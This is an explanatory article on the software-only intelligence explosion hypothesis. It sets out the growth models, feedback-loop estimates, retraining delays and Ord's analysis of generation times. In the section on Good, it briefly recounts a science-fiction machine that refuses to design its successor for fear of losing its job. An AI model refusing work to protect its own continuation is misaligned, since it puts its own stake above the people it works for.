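# The software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis

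## What the hypothesis claims and where it came from

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI so fast, on a fixed stock of computer chips, that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea that machines might design better machines, which would then design even better ones, dates from the mid-twentieth century. The much newer and narrower software-only version holds that better algorithms, training methods and data could drive this process without new chip factories or data centres.

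The question is now practical because AI already does a good deal of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which they did not do a year earlier. This speeds up the research, but it is disputed whether faster research could produce better AI that speeds it up further while the number of chips stayed the same.

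### Software, compute and the fixed stock of chips

AI developers can get better systems by using more compute (computing power for training, running and experimenting with AI) or by improving the software. In this debate, "software" means everything other than hardware that makes AI better: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the prompts and tools around a finished model (the "scaffolding"). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example of each approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so its gains came from compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a model that imitates internet text into a helpful assistant, was an advance in software.

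Some software advances let a model do the same job with less compute, and others let it do something new. Developers can often use the compute they save to give models new abilities, because a training method that needs half as much compute lets them train a larger model on the same chips.

The hypothesis assumes fixed hardware in order to isolate the effect of software. In practice, AI companies keep buying chips, and Forethought expects them to still be doing so when AI becomes able to do all of AI research. If software alone could produce an explosion, software and new chips together would be more likely to produce one. Even with fixed hardware, a company can change how it uses its chips. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies.

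A software loop could also run faster than a hardware loop. A developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip design helps only after someone has manufactured the chip and installed it in a data centre. Chan and colleagues say those manufacturing and construction cycles take years.

### The argument in premises

The case for the hypothesis has five steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

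1. AI systems come to do AI research, in parts at first and eventually all of it, at no greater cost than human researchers. The evidence here is what companies record about their own work, together with the scores of AI systems on research tasks.
2. This automation multiplies the research workforce. A company can copy a trained model as often as its chips allow, so the evidence is mostly arithmetic about how much work those chips can do.
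3. The larger workforce produces better AI, which then joins the workforce. The record of past software progress bears on this, and so do tests of whether a model can improve without repeating pretraining, the long first stage of its training.
4. Each round of improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice the research that the previous doubling took, the doublings come faster and faster; if it takes more than twice, they slow down. Economists estimate which case holds by fitting mathematical models to historical data on research effort.
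5. Nothing else holds the loop back. Data on how AI companies divide their spending between researchers and chips bear on this, as do the length of training runs and studies of the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Simulations and expert forecasts cover several of these steps at once. Most of the dispute is about the last two steps. Someone can accept that millions of AI copies will do all AI research and still expect progress to slow.

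Feedback is common in technology. Better chips, for example, power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it would do so much of the work of building its successor. As AI takes on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. They also argue that with a tenth as many human researchers, or researchers a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in research labour ought to matter too. The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because cutting the staff by nine tenths would leave chips idle, whereas multiplying it by ten would leave ten researchers competing for the chips that one uses now.

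### How large the automated workforce might be

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens (word fragments) a company's models could generate in a day by the number they need for a day of research. With the compute it has for running models, OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. This gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents. The token count per day of research could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. For comparison, the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

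The workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at today's pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as present systems do. Forethought says this assumption could fail because the first AI systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of running time to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects later efficiency gains to reduce this running time, so the larger workforce would be delayed rather than ruled out. The estimate also uses all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving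 none for customers. Headcount is also a crude measure of research ability because, as Chan and colleagues remark, a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

### What could slow the loop

Five frictions recur throughout the debate.

- Diminishing returns: researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work, and people or AI systems working side by side often duplicate one another's efforts.
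- Compute: researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and on a fixed stock the experiments may not multiply as fast as the researchers do.
- Data: the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028, and in fields such as biology the feedback that might replace it is slow and costly to collect.
- Hard-to-automate tasks: a few jobs that still need a human being could set the pace for everything else.
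- Slow processes: some steps take calendar time however many researchers are waiting, and a large training run can last three months or more.

### From Good to the software-only version

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The passage takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and neural networks.

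Good's argument covered hardware as well as software. In the same section, Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without considering whether each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. A machine might take a year to design a better one, which might then take two years to design the next. In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input blocks the loop.

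Later writers stated the missing premise explicitly, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists their terms chronologically. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called it the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Good had treated the premise as certain, but both terms recast it as a quantity that someone might measure.

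Early quantitative models combined software with hardware. In 2023 Davidson published a model through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in which software research, hardware research and spending on training all grow together. The model multiplies software by physical compute to get "effective compute", so one calculation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The research group Epoch AI treated software separately in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which examines whether the returns to software research are high enough for runaway growth.

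In March 2025 Eth and Davidson published a full analysis of the software-only case, which they called a "software intelligence explosion". They were responding to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often pointed to the time needed to design and manufacture better chips. That objection does not apply to a loop that needs no new chips. They supposed that AI had become able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, held hardware fixed from that point, and asked whether progress would then speed up or fizzle out. They drew on past rates of software progress and on the growth in the number of researchers behind it. Forethought judged an explosion "at least decently likely" under those conditions if human choices did not prevent it, but was not confident either way. Eth and Davidson acknowledged that past software progress took place while compute was growing fast,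 so more chips may have produced some of the gains they attributed to researchers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used the phrase "software-only singularity" for much the same idea that year.

By September 2026 the hypothesis had backing from inside the industry. The Chan paper has twenty-two authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Eth and Davidson, who framed the question, are also authors, so the paper is partly a restatement of their earlier work, now signed by a much wider group.

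The paper is more guarded than its title might suggest. Chan and colleagues hold that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that preliminary evidence "suggests that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible". They give no probability. They interpret the limited data as indicating that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but find the evidence on compute mixed. They have only indirect evidence about hard-to-automate tasks and no direct evidence about slow processes. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are still below the level that would set off an explosion but are probably getting close to it. Because an explosion could move faster than ordinary lawmaking, they want governments to act before anyone knows whether one will happen, by finding out what goes on inside AI companies, developing ways to steer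 or restrain the process, and preparing for its effects.

### Recursive self-improvement, automation, acceleration and explosion

Four terms run together in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from treating one as proof of another.

"Recursive self-improvement" is the loosest term. Broadly, it means any process in which AI helps to build better AI, which has been going on for years. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) found that some commentators use it that way, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that build their own successors. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that the technical literature's vocabulary groups together very different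 ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI systems carrying out AI research.

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task that human researchers do at an AI company, at no greater cost. This definition is about what AI is able to do, so people might keep their research jobs after that point because of regulation or slow adoption, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

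Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. Automation could instead bring a single burst of speed, a possibility that Good's argument leaves out. In an example from Forethought, software capacity doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year, but progress slows throughout. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, because the definition allows human labour as long as it doesn't grow.

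The literature uses "explosion" in two senses. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a strict mathematical sense, for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Some growth equations have such solutions, although no physical process can behave that way. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion of this kind. It is not sufficient, because progress could speed up by only a few per cent a year, or speed up sharply but reach a limit within weeks.

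## Mathematical models of when the loop speeds up

Most mathematical models of the hypothesis adapt an older economic model of how research produces new ideas. In these models, better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find. To illustrate these competing effects, Forethought imagines an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

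Suppose each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before. If two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the first doubling, four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes two and a quarter months, later ones are shorter still, and the workforce in the model becomes infinite after twelve months.

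### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the general version in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as follows, leaving out any limits from compute or data:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the total research work that people and AI systems do, expressed as a number of researchers.

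The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when labour increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, a fixed staff can add only the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the duplication of effort is nicknamed "stepping on toes" and the growing difficulty of finding ideas "fishing out".

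Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff and β above 0, the denominator rises while the numerator stays constant, so growth slows. To keep growth steady, a company has to multiply its research labour by 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so the multiplier is 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software quality therefore requires twice as many researchers if r is 1, and 41% more if r is 2.

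In Jones's account of the economy, the extra researchers came from population growth, which better technology had made possible. Under full automation the software supplies them directly. Suppose that effective labour grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and the proportional growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. Each doubling of A now supplies twice the labour, which is more than enough to hold the pace steady if r is above 1.

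Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. During steady growth, r equals λ/β, so economists can estimate it from the history of human research before any AI system can do all of the research itself.

The equation's form has only indirect support. Forethought notes that many technologies, such as solar panels and transistors, have improved by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes for decades. It considers its equation substantially more plausible than the main alternatives, but still counts it among the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

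### One case above the threshold and one below

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill fitted to the history of three fields of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to double training efficiency. A tenfold speed-up takes about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then the software would be about 500 times as efficient, and what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

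With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Starting at the same pace, nine doublings take more than six years.

| Doubling of A | Length at r = 1.39 (months) | Total elapsed | Length at r = 0.8 (months) | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
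| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After ten months both have produced at least two doublings, and most of the difference comes later.

How long the process takes depends as much on the starting pace as on r. Chan and colleagues begin from today's rate, but Forethought expects the sudden arrival of many automated researchers to cut the doubling time to perhaps a month or two before any further acceleration. If the first doubling took one month, the nine doublings would take less than four months.

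However, a λ of 1.40 is unusual, because models of this kind normally keep λ at or below 1 to allow for duplicated effort. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers help one another far more than they get in one another's way. The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up, while how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. The 17-month figure is therefore much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, which is itself uncertain.

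At exactly 1, progress would continue at a constant exponential rate. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the value to land there naturally, but Forethought suggests that people might bring it about by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID restrictions.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumptions of full automation and constant exponents used in the derivation so far. They draw AI research as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. A feedback loop is a path of arrows from software efficiency back to the rate at which efficiency improves, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. The strength of the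 whole system is the sum of the strengths of its loops. Progress speeds up without outside help while this total is above 1, continues at a constant exponential rate when it is exactly 1, and slows when it is below 1.

The basic model has two loops. In the direct loop, past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. In the core loop, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements faster. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 2%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 2, or 1. If the direct loop has a strength of −0.2 because ideas are getting harder to find, the total is 0.8 and progress slows.

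Jones's equation under full automation is a special case. The direct loop has a strength of 1−β, and the loop through research labour has a strength of λ, because labour rises one for one with A. The total is 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Ord uses the letter r for this total rather than for λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, and they are almost equal when β is close to 1, as it is in both worked cases, but can differ more when it is not. With λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505, λ/β is still 1.39, while Ord's quantity is about 1.20.

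The more general framework of Cunningham and colleagues can be used to calculate how much automation the loop needs. They rearrange their condition into a product of three terms, which must exceed 1 for progress to speed up: the return to research (r, or λ/β), the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to software efficiency. If r is 1.39, the product of the other two terms must exceed about 0.72, which means that a doubling of software efficiency must add at least 65% to effective research effort. If it adds less, because people still do most of the work or a shortage of chips delays experiments, progress slows even though r is above 1.

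In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham, who both co-wrote the paper, write that the link from capabilities to the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain in the chain. There is no good theory of how much more research a more intelligent system can do. Cunningham and colleagues argue that such a theory isn't needed because companies could measure the elasticity directly. From a rough calibration, they estimate that the current total is below the threshold.

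Elasticities can also change as AI improves, so crossing the threshold once does not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that begin when AI is good at improving only part of the system. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one stage a hundred times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage still uses as much compute as before. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

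The core loop needs only the capabilities that are useful for AI research. AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, and at mathematics and programming more widely, while improving at an ordinary pace at work that is harder to check. Efficiency gains would then accelerate, but most of the economy might be little affected.

The same method can include economic loops, in which more capable AI earns revenue that buys chips and data, which make AI more capable. These loops add to the software loop, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 might not speed up on its own but could with another 0.3 from investment. The software-only hypothesis assumes the economic loops contribute nothing, so it requires a stronger software loop.

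Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by a different route. Burtsev tracks whether a small gain in AI capability grows or dies away over successive development cycles, as an epidemiologist might track an infection. The "recursive reproduction number" is the extra research productivity that results from a gain, counting only the share that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, small gains compound from cycle to cycle.

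In Burtsev's model, more staff or more chips can make progress faster without changing this number. Similarly, a larger constant c in Jones's equation shortens every doubling by the same proportion but does not affect whether later doublings are shorter than earlier ones. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. Crossing the threshold may also look like ordinary progress, because a system that has just crossed it amplifies its gains very slowly. Burtsev adds that if improvements at one company spread quickly to others, the group could cross the threshold together even while each company alone remained below it.

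### More researchers or better ones

All these models depend on what A measures, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that no one knows how to weigh compute savings against new abilities in a single number.

The assumption that labour grows in proportion to A is easiest to defend if A is the efficiency of running a model. If each copy needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r use training efficiency, which lets a developer build a more capable model on the same chips rather than run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that effective labour rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they call "potentially questionable". Forethought instead counts a capability gain as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling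 of efficiency would. This definition makes the equation consistent but leaves open how to measure that output.

Ord concludes that models based on running efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. On that view, leaving out capability makes an explosion look harder to achieve than it is.

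*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that treating A as a single number can make an explosion look easier. It implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits A into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

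An explosion then needs two returns to exceed 1, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. With efficiency gains alone, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while the remaining human tasks hold everything up. With capability gains alone, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, so each gets less. In symbols, the two conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

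where η is the percentage rise in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the share of human-only tasks, for each 1% rise in A. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the ease with which more work on one research task can replace work on another. If η is 1, the first condition is simply r > 1. The second explains why an explosion does not require complete automation: in this model some tasks always remain for people, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

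Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data, using published studies of algorithmic progress for efficiency and METR's "time horizon" for capability. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. The return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, but the second only just. The ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80%.

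The 49% is not a forecast, because the model uses compute only to run automated researchers. A shortage of chips for training or experiments therefore cannot stop the process in it. The model's more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

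Even with a perfect list of abilities, researchers would still have to choose a scale for measuring them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI progress is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the units. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem because a change in the units of capability that weakens one link in their core loop strengthens the next, leaving the loop's overall strength unchanged.

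### Equations that run to infinity

In the 17-month example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that A becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence. Hardware speed is also limited. Economists have tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question. If software reached the physical limits of a fixed stock of chips, r would be zero, because more research could not improve the software further.

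An equation that eventually breaks down can still describe the process before that point. Biologists model a young population as growing exponentially, although growth slows once food or space runs short. Ord argues that a model with an infinite endpoint could likewise fit a short period very well, and that this period might cover an enormous range of capabilities. In the example, the first 17 months require a finite, 500-fold gain in efficiency. The practical question is whether existing chips allow that much improvement before r drops below 1.

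Ord argues that accelerating growth need not become infinite. In Jones's equation with E = kA, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time because A is raised to a constant power. If dA/dt were proportional to A × log A instead, growth would outpace every exponential but never become infinite. Growth would also stay finite if the monthly rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. Ord also argues that infinite growth would require each turn of the loop to take almost no time. Measurements over a limited period can support or weaken the case for an explosion but cannot settle it, because the outcome also depends on how growth continues afterward.

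Some quantities could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system gradually stopped making errors, its average time between failures would become infinite, but its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one family of computer tasks, but it might still learn more slowly than a person or lack originality.

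Chan and colleagues define the hypothesis as years of progress happening in months. Under that definition, it matters little whether the mathematical models predict infinite progress. If AI made research ten times faster and then never accelerated it again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the old pace.

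## Training time as a brake

The growth equation treats software progress as continuous, so each gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, many gains help only after a developer has trained a new model. Suppose researchers find a better network architecture a week after a three-month training run has begun. The model in training cannot use it, so the architecture will not speed up research until the next model has finished its own three-month run.

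Pretraining takes up most of the training time and occupies a large data centre for months. Post-training is shorter, but in March 2025 Forethought saw signs that it was growing longer and contributing more of a model's abilities. Time could therefore shift from pretraining to post-training without the total falling much.

The delay matters most late in an explosion. In the 17-month example, four of the nine doublings of efficiency come in roughly the last three months. If every gain needed a new three-month training run, the AI systems doing the research in month 17 would incorporate only the advances made by month 14, when software was about a sixteenth as efficient. The equation assumes that they incorporate every advance made by month 17. The real lag would be smaller than three months, because some gains need no new pretraining run.

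### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could put the whole gain into a more capable model, or cut the next run to a third of that length and put the remaining tenfold gain into capability. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, run length could approach zero, and retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

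The length of a training run is also partly a commercial choice. Developers weigh the value of finishing early against the current and expected future price of compute. If models went out of date within weeks, finishing early would be worth much more.

If the first run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the one before, the runs last 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. Their total approaches 3 / (1 − ½), or six months, but never exceeds it, however many runs there are. The table compares this series with runs that never get shorter and with runs that halve until they reach a floor of one month.

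| Runs completed | Months elapsed, every run 3 months | Months elapsed, each run half the last | Months elapsed, halving to a floor of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.63 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 5.91 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.99 | 12.5 |

If the first training run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the one before, the schedule soon becomes implausible, since the tenth run would last about four hours. If runs can't be shorter than one month, the developer eventually settles at twelve runs a year. If each new model then improves on the last by the same proportion, progress is again exponential, with three times the growth rate that three-month runs would allow.

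To train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips, a developer has to halve the computation. This uses up one doubling of training efficiency without making the model more capable. Davidson estimates the resulting delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Forethought describes as rough. The central estimate is that, if retraining took no time, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Halving the training time takes a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

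Retraining slows acceleration more when acceleration is faster. In Jones's equation under full automation, the pace of progress doubles after 1/(λ−β) doublings of A. That is about five doublings with exponents of 0.70 and 0.505, which is close to Davidson's figure. With the 1.40 and 1.01 of the 17-month example, it is about two and a half, and adding one doubling for retraining makes the acceleration about 40% slower. In the most aggressive scenario that Davidson considers, the pace doubles after one doubling of software, or two with retraining. Retraining never turns acceleration into deceleration in this analysis, because it adds only one doubling to a finite number.

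Davidson treats software research and training as sequential, but in practice they overlap, so the delay may be smaller than estimated. The analysis also assumes that developers can spread training across their chips well enough to finish in half the time. If they cannot, Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more.

A spreadsheet model in the same note produces far longer delays. It begins when AI has just automated all AI research and training algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. Half the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training the AI that does the research. That AI has already been trained for 100 days, so the extra training has little effect at first. After 60 days, the algorithms are four times as efficient as at the start, but the AI's total effective training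 has risen by only 60%.

If software has to double three times before the pace doubles, the spreadsheet reaches infinity in about five months when every improvement takes effect at once. With retraining, it takes about 16 months, or 10 if the initial training run lasted 30 days instead of 100. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless developers have already shortened their training runs or can make large gains without retraining.

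The two analyses disagree because they differ on how long training runs are when full automation arrives. The 20% figure is based on developers gradually shortening their runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by then. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. If AI takes over research abruptly, training time should therefore slow progress more afterwards.

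### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

Ord treats the length of the loop, or generation time, as a separate variable. It is the time between one AI system and the improved system that takes over its research role. Epidemiologists use the same term for the time between one infection and the next one it causes.

Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also has a generation time, because sound has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth curve to describe the process well. The steps in an AI loop can last for months, so a smooth curve leaves out important delays.

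Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that advances a round at a time:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the system's capability after n rounds, and f(A_n) is the gain it can produce in the next round. Suppose the gain is the square of capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. If each round takes three months, these four rounds take a year. Capability grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds has taken place and each has added a finite amount.

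The continuous version of this rule is dA/dt = A², with time measured in rounds. Starting from A = 2, A reaches infinity after half a round, which is six weeks into the first training run, before any improved system exists.

Doubling times can hide the same problem. In the step-by-step version, the average doubling time falls from about eight weeks in the first round to about eight days in the fourth, although every round still takes three months. Someone who saw only the doubling times might conclude that growth would become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time is fixed, however steeply the gains rise.

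Infinite growth becomes possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

The condition on time is called the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. The condition on gains is called the "boundlessness condition". Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

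Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. If round n takes 3/n months, the first four rounds take 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, although about 91,000 would fit into the first three years. Rounds that each take half as long as the one before do meet the condition.

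The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used such a halving series in 1985. As Ord recounts, Solomonoff supposed that AI systems would do the research that doubles computing speed. Each doubling would make these researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years.

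Solomonoff's example concerns hardware, but the same mathematics applies to software that shortens its own training runs. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not grow exponentially for the total time across all generations to be finite. The total is finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but infinite if it is only n times as fast.

### From human speed to a plateau

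Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains loops of very different lengths. Replacing the lithography that makes today's most advanced chips would take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting an agent's scaffolding can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the process, so they are likely to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffolding around an unchanged model will probably improve for a while and then stop.

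With a floor on generation time, and a constant proportional gain per round, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases.

1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
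4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

If each round doubles capability and rounds shorten from three months to one, annual growth rises from 16-fold to about 4,000-fold. An equation in which capability becomes infinite at a finite time would stop fitting at the end of the second phase.

The plateau could lie well below the highest possible intelligence. On a fixed set of chips, even the best neural network might fall far short of what some other kind of algorithm could do. Training data might lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. Ord also suggests that a system could become so large or complex that improvement stalls before it is close to optimal.

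### Finite but very fast growth

A process that never reaches infinite capability in finite time can still grow faster than one that does. Ord contrasts two imaginary processes, one steep and one shallow. In the steep process, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the shallow process, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first round and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the shallow process reaches infinite capability in finite time.

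If both processes start with a capability of 1 and a first round of three months, the steep one completes four rounds in a little over six months, and its capability is then a 620-digit number. The shallow one reaches a capability of only about 52 after ten years and needs about 25 years to reach infinity. Someone worried about the next few years would have far more reason to fear the steep process.

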